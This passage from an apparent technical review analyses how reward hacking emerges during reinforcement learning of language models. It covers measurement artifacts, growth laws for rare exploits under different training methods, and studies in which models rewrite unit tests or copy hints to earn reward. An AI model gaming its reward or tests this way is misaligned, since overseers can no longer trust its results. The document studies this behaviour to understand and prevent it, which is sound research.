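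The score can also stay high with little hacking. When the copied model trained on the true reward, its hacking rate fell to 3% but its score remained at about 0.73. As a forecast for that stretch of training, the score would have been a false alarm. But the model quickly returned to hacking once the flawed proxy came back, which its low hacking rate gave no reason to expect. The score also relies on asking about a set of known hacks, so a new exploit might not register.

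### Runs that differ only in their seed

Beigi and colleagues measured the 40-step lead on curves averaged over runs, and averaging changes the shape of a transition. If ten runs each jumped from 0% to 100% hacking in a single step, the first at step 50, the next at step 60 and so on up to step 140, the average would rise by 10 points every 10 steps and look like slow, steady growth. When every run jumps like this, the average hacking rate at any step is the share of runs that have already jumped, so the steepness of the average curve depends only on how spread out the jumps are.

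If each run climbs at a finite speed, both effects add up. Suppose the log-odds rise by r per step in every run, and the onsets vary between runs with standard deviation σ. The width of the averaged climb, measured as a standard deviation in steps, is then

√(π²/(3r²) + σ²).

For the invented run alone, with r = 0.1, the width is 18 steps.

Deng and colleagues had a 23.5% error when they forecast the onset in five runs from five others of the same set-up. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, that implies σ is about 40% of the median onset. For a set-up with an onset near step 92, σ would be about 36 steps, and the averaged climb would be 40 steps wide, more than twice the width of the climb in any one run.

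Psychologists have long known that averages can hide sudden changes. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, cites Estes's warning that an average learning curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group average rises gradually. *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, identifies group averaging as one reason for the view that animals learn slowly, although many go from novice to expert quickly.

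Training a single run avoids the smoothing but can give a misleading onset. Suppose one set-up has a median onset at step 92 and another at step 115, with a 40% spread between runs in each. A researcher who trains one run of each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, and one who compares medians of five runs each would still do so more than a fifth of the time. So a single sharp curve can be good evidence that a policy changed quickly, but it is unreliable for estimating when that set-up usually changes.

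Averaging across runs also makes it hard to interpret how far a warning sign precedes hacking. The average hacking rate in Beigi and colleagues' experiment levels off near 65%, so it could pass 25% when fewer than half of the runs have started hacking. The 40-step lead is the gap between two averages. In an individual run the lead could be longer or shorter, and the warning might not come before the hacking at all.

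### Averages over prompts

Averaging over prompts can hide a failure in the same way. If the true reward rises by 0.3 points on 90% of prompts and falls by 2 points on the other 10%, the average goes up by 0.07.

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) looked for such cases in small language models about the size of GPT-2. The models trained mostly on a reward model's score, and two larger language models judged how helpful their answers were. From 61 checkpoint records, Abahana made 1,920 comparisons between answers to the same 64 prompts at neighboring checkpoints. A comparison counted as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose and the first judge's score fell.

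In 3 of 12 training set-ups, some individual prompts showed reward hacking but the checkpoint averages did not. The 95% interval for that share is 0 to 50%, and one of the three set-ups was included because of a single comparison out of 128. The count also depends on how large a change must be to qualify. Requiring both scores to move by at least 0.2 reduced the hacking comparisons from 127 to 86 and the hacking cases in the averages from 4 to 0.

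Much of this apparent hacking could be noise. Both scores moved in 448 comparisons. If they had moved at random, each of the four combinations would have come up about 112 times. The actual counts were 127 for hacking, 122 for the reverse, 100 for both rising and 99 for both falling, which is within the range of chance.

Abahana's evidence that hacking clusters on particular prompts has the same weakness. Hacking recurred on 38 prompts, but scattering the 127 cases at random over the 64 prompts would also give about 38 prompts with two or more cases.

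Abahana trained a model to predict hacking, and it did clearly better than guessing. But its strongest warning sign was a high previous judge score, and a low previous reward-model score also counted toward a warning. Chance would produce both signs, because unusually high scores tend to fall next time and unusually low ones tend to rise.

Some individual cases do look like real failures. In one, the model began recommending products that don't exist in its answer about tax software, and the two judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4 while the reward model's score rose. But Abahana used one judgment per answer and no repeated seeds, so the study illustrates how averages can hide failures but doesn't measure how often they do. Sampling several answers per prompt at each checkpoint would separate real declines from chance variation.

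### Logarithmic axes

Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. Later onsets therefore look more sudden, even if the policy changes at the same speed. The invented run climbs from 10% to 90% between about steps 70 and 114. That climb takes up 15% of the width of an ordinary axis covering 300 steps and 8.5% of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 300. If it happened 100 steps later, it would still take up 15% of the ordinary axis but only 4% of the logarithmic one.

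Logarithmically spaced checkpoints help catch an exploit while it is still rare, but they can also make a later rise look sudden. Five of EleutherAI's eight checkpoints fall within the first 44 steps, and there are none between steps 100 and 228, so an exploit that became common in that interval would appear as a single jump.

### Which checkpoint to report

Some experiments measure only a few stages of training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models returned two files, one with the solution and one with the test that checked it, so they could either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test. The researchers first fine-tuned most of the models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to cheat, and then applied reinforcement learning.

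Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the cheating spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, at three stages: before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. For one model, Qwen3-8B, 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests cheated after fine-tuning, and 17% did after reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning actively triggered the hacking. The increase is probably real, since with about 100 passing solutions at each stage the difference would be more than three standard errors. But we can't tell from two measurements whether the rate rose steadily, jumped, or went above 17% and came back down.

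Hacking on the puzzle itself was tracked throughout training, and several models went from nearly 0% to frequent hacking within 100 steps. The plotted curves are rolling averages, which turn an instant jump into a ramp as long as the averaging window, so the true climbs may be steeper than they appear.

Measured hacking rates also depend on how a checkpoint generates its answers. The two most affected models peaked at 80–90% hacking during training but passed 96% in the final evaluation. The final checkpoint of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable next token and 85.0% when it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities. Reinforcement learning normally uses random sampling, so much of the gap between training and final evaluation probably comes from the change of method rather than further growth in hacking. Always choosing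 the most probable token also acts like a cutoff, because a small change in probabilities can change the whole answer.

Final checkpoints can hide differences in timing. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues made 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples cheating ones. All three versions of Llama-3.2-3B ended near 80% hacking, but the training curves show that hacking began later in the 5% version. With Qwen2.5-3B, the final rates also differed, at about 19% for the 5% version and roughly 45–52% for the others.

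Reporting the best checkpoint creates a different bias. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a researcher who stopped at step 100 would have reported a true reward of 0.49, while one who waited until the end would have reported 0.12. Choosing the peak also exaggerates the fall that follows. If ten checkpoints had the same true success rate of 49% and the researcher tested each on 256 independent rollouts, the best of them would appear to score about 54% by luck. A later, equally good checkpoint would seem to have lost about 5 points. This effect is much too small to explain the 37-point fall that Beigi and colleagues measured, but a dip of a few points after a reported peak may be due entirely to luck.

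## How training amplifies a rare exploit

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy tries. If a policy uses an exploit in one rollout out of a thousand, training can reward it only that often, so the exploit spreads slowly at first. As it becomes more common, training rewards it more often and it spreads faster. This smooth process can produce a long flat stretch and then a steep rise in the exploit rate, even with perfect scoring and a checkpoint at every step.

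Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, traced plateaus in reinforcement learning to the same feedback. A policy generates its own training data, so what it does now limits what it can learn next. They found that a policy can pass through several plateaus in a row, learning one thing at a time even when learning in parallel would work better.

### A policy with two behaviors

A simplified model shows how long the flat stretch can last. The policy faces one task, which it either attempts honestly or, with probability p, exploits. The exploit earns Δ more proxy reward than the honest attempt. The model uses exact averages instead of sampled rollouts and treats training as a continuous series of tiny updates.

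The policy stores a number for each behavior, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The log-odds of the exploit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the exploit's logit minus the honest attempt's. A small rise in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dz/dt,

where t counts training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Training methods differ in how fast they raise z.

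**Plain policy gradient** moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. According to the formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), each logit moves in proportion to the behavior's own probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average. The exploit's advantage is (1 − p)Δ, and the honest attempt's is −pΔ. Multiplied by their probabilities, these give p(1 − p)Δ for the exploit and minus the same amount for the honest attempt. The log-odds therefore rise at a rate of 2Δp(1 − p), and

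dp/dt = 2Δ(p(1 − p))².

A rare exploit grows slowly for two reasons. The policy seldom samples it, so its logit changes little, and a given change in the logit has little effect on a probability close to zero.

**Natural gradient** rescales each update to allow for how strongly the logits affect the probabilities. Each logit then moves by the advantage alone, without the factor for the behavior's probability. The log-odds rise at the constant rate Δ, and

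dp/dt = Δp(1 − p).

The invented run in the two previous sections followed this law.

**Group-normalized rewards** are the basis of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Deng and colleagues used. GRPO draws a group of rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If each behavior always earns the same reward, the standard deviation in a large group is Δ√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the plain update by it gives

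dp/dt = 2(p(1 − p))^(3/2).

The size of the reward gap cancels out, so in this model an exploit that earns slightly more reward than honest work grows as fast as one that earns far more.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the same correction in a different way. They show that several training methods for language models maximize increasing functions of the probability of success, p. Plain policy gradient maximizes p itself, while GRPO with large groups approximately maximizes arcsin(√p), whose slope contains the factor 1/√(p(1 − p)). If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, the function would be close to the log-odds, and maximizing the log-odds gives the natural-gradient law in the two-behavior model.

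Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions over p, since all of them have the same best policy. But they allow that the choice may affect the path to it, and for a rare exploit the effect is large. For a small starting probability p₀, the time until the exploit reaches 50% is approximately

- ln(1/p₀)/Δ with natural gradient,
- 1/√p₀ with rewards normalized in large groups,
- 1/(2Δp₀) with plain policy gradient.

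Making the exploit 100 times rarer adds 4.6/Δ to the delay with natural gradient. It multiplies the delay by 10 with group-normalized rewards and by 100 with plain policy gradient.

The table compares three runs in which the exploit starts at 0.1%. The learning rates are set so that the exploit reaches 50% at step 100 in each run.

| Training method | Hacking rate at step 50 | Step at which 256 rollouts could detect it | Steps from 10% to 90% | Step at 50% if it started at 0.01% |
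|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 3.1% | 36 | 64 | 133 |
| Group-normalized | 0.4% | 72 | 17 | 317 |
| Plain policy gradient | 0.2% | 91 | 3 | 989 |

With plain policy gradient, the hacking rate rises from about 2% at step 95 to 98% at step 105. The policy follows one smooth equation throughout, even though the curve looks like a sudden switch. A researcher who samples 256 rollouts per checkpoint also gets less early warning, 9 steps compared with 64 under natural gradient.

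The law also determines which extrapolation works. With natural gradient, the log-odds follow a straight line, so a line through the early points gives the right onset. With group-normalized rewards or plain policy gradient, the log-odds curve upward, and the same line gives an onset that is far too late. While the exploit is rare, 1/√p changes almost linearly for group-normalized rewards, and 1/p does for plain policy gradient. Plotting those would give a usable forecast, but only for someone who knew the law and could measure exploit rates of 0.1% or 0.2%, which takes thousands of rollouts.

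### Why larger groups find rare exploits sooner

The group-normalized law assumes groups large enough to contain the exploit. If p is 0.1% and each group has 16 rollouts, 98.4% of groups contain no exploit. If all the honest attempts in such a group fail, every rollout has the same reward and the standard deviation is zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that GRPO programs typically skip such prompts, which then contribute nothing to the update.

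When one exploit does appear among honest failures, GRPO gives it a large weight. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if a share p̂ of the group succeeds, each success has a normalized advantage of

√((1 − p̂)/p̂).

If only one of G rollouts succeeds, its normalized advantage is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

The average effect of an update on a rare exploit is the product of three factors: the chance that a group contains the exploit (about G·p), the weight of one rollout in the group average (1/G), and the exploiting rollout's normalized advantage (√(G − 1)). This gives p√(G − 1), which also follows from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups. While an exploit is much rarer than one per group, its growth therefore follows the plain policy gradient law, but √(G − 1) times faster. Once most groups contain several exploits, growth follows the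 law for large groups. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt about doubles the speed of the early phase.

Deng and colleagues trained with 16, 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt and found that more rollouts could make reward hacking start earlier. They attribute this to the policy being more likely to find a rare hack when it has more rollouts. In the average update, though, the smaller weight of each rollout cancels the higher chance of discovery, and the remaining gain comes from the normalization.

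Deng and colleagues normally trained on 16 prompts per step. An exploit with a rate of 0.01% would turn up about once in 39 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and about once in 10 steps with 64. Runs with few rollouts per prompt can therefore differ widely in when the exploit first earns any reward.

All of this assumes small updates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead analyzes GRPO as if each round of training found the best policy outright, subject to a penalty β for moving away from the starting policy. If we ignore a small smoothing constant, its formula implies that the exploit's log-odds after each round equal their starting value plus 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is the exploit's rate in the previous round. This added term is 16 times larger at p = 0.1% than at 50%, so a rare exploit would spread without a long delay. Real training takes limited steps and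 estimates the average from small groups, so it probably follows the slow laws much more closely. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's update, could also change the shape of the curve.

### Five words with different starting rates

Prime Intellect's experiment with forest stories is the closest thing to a direct test of these laws. Each run secretly rewarded Meta's Llama 3.2 1B for using one particular word. The table compares the number of steps until half the stories contained the word with the predictions of the three laws, each scaled to match the result for the most common word.

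| Word | Starting rate | Observed steps to 50% | Natural gradient | Group-normalized | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

With this scaling, the group-normalized law comes closest overall. Natural gradient matches "midnight" but is far too fast for the three rarest words, and plain policy gradient is far too slow for every word.

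The ranking is uncertain because it depends on which word sets the scale. "Tuesday" was at 47.7% at step 100, so it would have reached 50% at about step 101. Scaled to that point, the plain law predicts 3, 11, 35 and 51 steps for the other four words, all within 9 steps of the observed values. Natural gradient fits poorly with either scaling. If the 128 rollouts in each batch formed a single group, the correction for finite groups would also raise the group-normalized predictions for the three rarest words to roughly 60, 80 and 130 steps.

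The starting rates are a bigger problem. They exactly match 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 occurrences in 640 stories, so the rate for "Tuesday" apparently comes from one story. One occurrence is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%, and two occurrences, for "copper", with 0.04% to 1.1%. These counts are too small to show which of the three rarest words was really the rarest. The table also gives only one time for each word, and repeated runs of the same set-up can differ a lot.

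"Tuesday" and "copper" differed in their effect on the stories as well as in their starting rates. Training on "Tuesday" shifted the rates of nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose 20 points and "seven" rose 12, while words like "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect thinks the language model had to write a different kind of story for a weekday to fit in. Training on "copper" caused almost no such shifts, because a copper key or copper-colored leaves suit a forest. The delay for "Tuesday" may therefore include time spent learning a new kind of story, which a model of training with only two behaviors leaves out.

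Prime Intellect instead says that each doubling of the starting rate saves 3 to 5 steps above about 1%, and that the relationship flattens below 1%. The first claim is based on only two words, since "whisper", the only other common word, started at 84%. The second is hard to reconcile with the table. Between "midnight" and "Tuesday", the starting rate halves a little over three times and the delay grows by more than 82 steps, or about 25 steps for each halving. The slow growth below one occurrence per group would explain this increase better than a flattening would.

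A more informative experiment would use a single word and vary its starting rate by rewording the prompt. It would measure each starting rate on tens of thousands of stories and train several seeds at each rate.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that rare ones just take longer to learn. That holds in the model for any p₀ above zero, but a training run has a fixed length. Under the plain law, the exploit that took 100 steps starting from a rate of 0.1% would take about 100,000 steps from one in a million. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on their number puzzle without first showing them cheating solutions, only two learned to hack. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after it had seen such solutions. We can't tell from the laws whether it would have hacked in a longer run or hardly ever tried the exploit.

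### Competition from the honest task

The delay depends on more than rarity. In another series of experiments, Prime Intellect asked for short texts that met formal requirements, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and no capital letters. The total reward was a weighted sum of the score on these checks and a hidden bonus for the word "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the bonus the same and varied how the checks counted toward the reward.

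| How the checks counted | Score on the checks | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

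The word spread fastest when the policy couldn't improve on the honest task, either because the task was out of reach or because it was already perfect. Prime Intellect calls this competition between gradients. The two-behavior model suggests a more specific mechanism, if the company normalized its rewards as GRPO does. Let w be the weight of the hidden bonus and V the variance of the honest scores within a group. The standard deviation of the total reward is then about

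√(w²p(1 − p) + (1 − w)²V).

If every text gets the same honest score, V is zero and the word grows by the group-normalized law. If the honest scores vary a lot, the second term dominates while the word is rare, so the division no longer boosts the word and it grows at the slower pace of plain policy gradient. Nobody has tested this explanation, but logging V could test it.

The gap between 38 and 77 steps is large, but the smaller gaps in the table may be noise. In a separate series on prompts, the run with no added instruction took 64 steps. If that run had the same set-up as the one that took 58, chance alone can move the result by six steps.

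Some attempts to block the exploit made it appear sooner or more often. Prime Intellect added a check that banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains, and hacking increased, apparently because the ban also made the honest score harder to raise. In the prompt series, an instruction to avoid metals and metallic colors moved the onset of hacking from step 64 to step 41. Naming metals may have made the model more likely to say "silver" before any training. Sampling the untrained model with and without the instruction would test this. When the instruction instead allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, hacking began at step 51. In a three-billion-parameter model, hacking began at step 53 with the ban on metals and at step 66 with the ordinary prompt, but did not begin within 100 steps with the permissive prompt. Because the permissive prompt had opposite effects on the two models,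 these results are probably noisy.

Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of the moment the word reaches half the texts, and treats the peak as the mechanism of the takeoff. But a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 whatever makes p rise. The finding would also hold for a true jump between two checkpoints, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

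### When hacks and correct answers earn the same reward

In many coding tasks a successful hack earns exactly what a correct program earns. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works out which of the two then gains ground. It sorts responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H), which the checker accepts although they are wrong, and rejected ones (N). It assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response. For each group, the vector s is the change in the policy's parameters that most quickly raises the logarithm of the group's probability. If q is the hacked share of accepted responses, Proposition 3.2 states that q grows exactly when

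(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q·|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The paper calls the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. Suppose training teaches a model to write code that compiles. That helps correct programs and hacks alike, and if it helps hacks more, the leakage is positive. The second term, hack bias, reflects the fact that hacks pull each update toward themselves in proportion to their share. It is never negative. If the leakage is negative, the hacked share grows only above the threshold

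q > −(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) / |s_H − s_G|².

This looks like a tipping point, but the vectors change during training, so the threshold moves too.

In the simplest case, a single prompt with a separate logit for each group, the condition has a plain meaning. If g and h are the probabilities of correct answers and hacks, the log-odds of a hack among accepted responses change at the rate

(1 − g − h)(h − g).

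The hacked share grows only if hacks are already more common than correct answers. If 1% of answers are hacks, the hacked share shrinks when 10% of answers are correct and grows when 0.5% are. A rare exploit can therefore stay rare for most of training on problems the policy often solves, but take over on problems the policy almost never solves.

When responses share parameters, hacks can win out from a smaller starting share. The paper simulates tasks with a single decision in which hacks start at 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted responses. At 10%, correctness and reward both improve. At 50%, correctness falls from the start. At 30%, correctness improves and then declines, although correct answers outnumber hacks by more than two to one at first. Under the simple rule, the hacked share should have shrunk, but it grew, so the shared parameters must have lowered the threshold from 50% to below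 30%. All three curves come from the same smooth equation and differ only in their starting points.

The paper also tests a half-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to given rules. The checker reads only the last two digits, and every prompt includes a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Fine-tuning first taught the model to produce a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, and 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows that an even split between correct answers and copied hints need not last. It measured the policy only at rounds 0, 5, 10 and 20, so it provides little evidence about how abruptly the split changed.

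Proposition 3.2 assumes exact gradients and a fixed checker. It gives the direction in which the hacked share is moving at a single moment of training, but not where the share will end up.

### An exploit that pays better and still waits

An exploit can also earn more reward than honest work and still remain rare for a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and exact gradients. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, use the same starting points with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with 5% on the best action, 1% on the second-best and 94% on the worst, it is close to the best policy after 100 iterations. When it starts with 1% on the best action and 5% on the second-best, it moves toward the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 iterations to leave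 it.

The highest-reward action represents an exploit, the second-highest honest work, and the lowest failure. In the slow run, honest work starts out five times as common as the exploit and receives most of the early reinforcement. Once honest work dominates, the exploit's advantage is only 0.1, and its low probability shrinks the update further. An engineer would see thousands of iterations of good behavior and then a collapse, even though the exploit had the highest reward from the first step.

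Mei and Osband propose a change to the update that mostly ignores actions with below-average rewards, especially rare ones. They prove that the policy then leaves such a trap within a time of

(4K/(Δε)) · ln(π_j/π_1),

where K is the number of actions, Δ the reward gap between the best action and the dominant one, ε the starting probability of everything except the dominant action, π_j the dominant action's starting probability and π_1 the best action's. They describe the bound as logarithmic, but it also contains 1/ε. If the exploit is the only alternative to honest work, ε is the exploit's own starting rate, and the bound grows at least as fast as 1/p₀. Their method removes the interference of bad actions, and it can't spare a lone rare action the wait.

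### Why the starting rate doesn't fix the onset

The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues are by far the largest set of hacking curves. They cover 33 combinations of loophole, model and training settings and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Onset is the step at which half the rollouts hack. Among runs that started from the same policy, onset varied widely with the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the order of the problems. It also varied between runs with identical settings, so Deng and colleagues forecast a distribution of onsets rather than a single step.

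The growth laws suggest one reason the starting rate is a poor guide to how fast hacking grows. A policy that hacks every problem 1% of the time has the same average rate as one that hacks 2% of the problems half the time. If a push on one problem raises hacking on all of them equally, the two-behavior model with groups of 16 gives the first policy nearly four times as strong a push, because most of the second policy's groups contain no hack to reward.

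The SimHack simulator tracks each problem separately. It estimates how often the untrained policy hacks or solves each problem, using 1,024 rollouts per problem for the main loophole, and stores these rates as log-odds. At each simulated step, it draws rollouts and scores them relative to the others for the same problem, much as GRPO does. It then shifts the log-odds using a multiplicative term, which amplifies or damps the changes that training has already made, and an additive term, which lets a hack on one problem raise the hacking rate on others.

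The simulator's forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average over the eight unseen set-ups, against 23.5% for forecasts from five real runs. The individual errors look like this:

| Set-up of the 4-billion-parameter model | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
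| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |

The zero errors in the first row may not reflect forecasting skill. A run that never reaches 50% gets its last step as its onset, so if none of the runs with the lower learning rate reached 50%, both methods were bound to be exactly right. Without that row, the simulator still has the lower average error, at 12.9% against 26.9% for the other method. Some of its remaining error comes from chance in the real runs, since two sets of five runs from the same set-up differ by about a quarter. The tests in a later section address how far successful forecasts of this kind count against a real switch.

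The order of the problems had a strong effect. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, and correct programs for them are too rare to compete much with hacks. This fits the simple case of Proposition 3.2, in which hacks gain only where they outnumber correct answers.

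They also used the simulator to pick four problem orders meant to delay hacking, then trained real models on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the share of honest correct programs before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79. With the same reward and starting policy, an exploit can therefore take about twice as long to dominate when the problems come in a different order.

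The additive term also identifies the problems that spread hacking to others. In the set-up with visible example tests, the three highest-ranked problems led the model to write shortcut programs, such as one that returned memorized answers for the example inputs and zero for everything else. This kind of memorization was rare at first but came to dominate those runs.

### Curves that fall before they rise

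A mathematical model with only one exploit can only predict a hacking rate that steadily rises or steadily falls. But in *From Rebound to Remedy*, test rewriting faded after about step 10 and returned after about step 25. Wu and Tang trained two language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests, even if the model had rewritten them.

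The early and late rewrites were different exploits. At first the models replaced the tests with their own checks, which their programs then failed, so they earned little reward. Later they replaced the tests with print statements, which can't fail. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase in between taught the models what kind of output passes, but they didn't test this, and the growth laws offer a simpler explanation. The version with checks was common and earned little reward, so training suppressed it. The version with print statements earned high reward but was perhaps very rare at first, and it may have been growing all along below the level that 256 rollouts per step can detect. A single curve for "test rewriting" combines the two versions, so it shows a dip after the first declines and before the second becomes common enough to detect. Counting them separately in the saved rollouts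 would show whether the second was already spreading during the honest phase.

The dip also depended on how well the models could solve the problems. When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. On the harder set, the trained Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when it could rewrite the tests. Without that access, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

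## When a different policy becomes the best one for the proxy

The growth laws in the previous section start from an exploit that is rare but already earns more proxy reward than honest work. An exploit can also earn less than honest work at first and more as the policy's skill improves, as covering the dust sensor did for the cleaning robot. This is the best argument that some sharp transitions are real, because it doesn't depend on any flaw in scoring or sampling.

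### Honest work against an improving exploit

Suppose a policy can approach a task in two ways. Honest work earns a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.8. The exploit earns a proxy reward of q, which grows with the policy's skill, and a true reward of 0. A perfect optimizer always picks whichever earns more proxy reward, so it works honestly while q is below 0.8 and uses the exploit once q is above 0.8. When q passes 0.8, the true reward drops from 0.8 to 0, but the proxy reward doesn't jump, because it equals the larger of 0.8 and q.

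Trained policies are not perfect optimizers. A common way to model an imperfect one is to let it choose at random, with probabilities that favor the higher reward. A number called the temperature, T, sets how random the choice is. The exploit's share of rollouts is then

1/(1 + exp((0.8 − q)/T)).

| Exploit's proxy reward q | Exploit share at T = 0.05 | Average proxy reward at T = 0.05 | Average true reward at T = 0.05 | Exploit share at T = 0.01 |
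|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.8% | 0.80 | 0.79 | about 0% |
| 0.70 | 12% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.005% |
| 0.78 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.82 | 60% | 0.81 | 0.32 | 88% |
| 0.90 | 88% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 99.995% |

The exploit's share climbs from 10% to 90% while q rises by 4.39T, which is 0.22 at the higher temperature and 0.044 at the lower one. The curve gets steeper as the temperature falls, but it is continuous at any temperature above zero. The behavior still switches, because every rollout is either honest work or the exploit. A finer score would not flatten the curve, since the average true reward involves no cutoff.

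The proxy reward barely moves during the change. At T = 0.05, it stays between 0.79 and 0.81 while q rises from 0.60 to 0.82 and the true reward falls from 0.79 to 0.32. An engineer who tracked q could anticipate the crossing, but the average proxy reward would look flat.

The transition looks even steeper when plotted against skill if the exploit takes several steps. For a four-action exploit like the one described earlier, which earns a proxy reward of 1 when every action succeeds, q is s⁴, where s is the chance of getting each action right. It passes 0.8 when s is about 0.946. At T = 0.01, the exploit's share rises from about 0.5% when s is 0.93 to 99% when s is 0.96, so an improvement of three percentage points in an ordinary skill is enough to replace nearly all the honest work.

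Lower temperatures give researchers less warning. With 256 rollouts per checkpoint, a researcher could detect the exploit from about q = 0.58 at T = 0.05, but only from about q = 0.76 at T = 0.01. The log-odds of the exploit are (q − 0.8)/T, which is linear in q, so a researcher could in principle extrapolate from early measurements to the crossing at q = 0.8. At T = 0.01, though, those measurements could only come from the short range between about q = 0.76 and 0.8.

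### What a penalty for change does to the crossing

Language-model training often starts from a policy that rarely uses the exploit and penalizes movement away from that policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential function of its proxy reward. If the exploit's starting rate is p₀, its log-odds in the two-policy example become

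ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (q − 0.8)/T,

where T is now the strength of the penalty.

An exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts reaches half of them only when q exceeds 0.8 by 6.9T. At T = 0.01, that happens at q = 0.87. At T = 0.05, it would require q = 1.15. If the proxy reward cannot exceed 1, q never gets that high, and the exploit's share never rises above about 5%. A strong enough penalty can therefore prevent the switch.

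Weakening the penalty can also trigger the switch when skill stays fixed. If q is 0.9 and the exploit starts at 0.1%, roughly halving the penalty from T = 0.021 to T = 0.011 raises the exploit's share from 10% to 90%. The traffic experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with nearly all of the change happening within a factor of four in penalty strength. The similarity is only rough because their penalty has a different mathematical form.

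These formulas describe the policy that training would eventually reach at each level of skill. Because a rare exploit becomes more common only slowly at first, a real policy can start hacking well after the exploit has become the better choice.

The example also predicts more hacking when honest work yields less reward. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested a version of this. They planted exploits in text-based puzzles, and five language models could find them through a mock file system. A program recorded every use of a planted exploit, so the measurement didn't depend on a judge. The researchers then made three puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle.

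For most models and puzzles, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty, as we would expect if the models choose fairly randomly but lean toward whichever approach is likelier to succeed. But Roth and colleagues ran each combination only 10 times, so each rate has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and a jump between two neighboring difficulty levels could easily look like a gradual rise. They also tested finished models without training them on these puzzles.

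### Opposite rankings and the corners of the policy space

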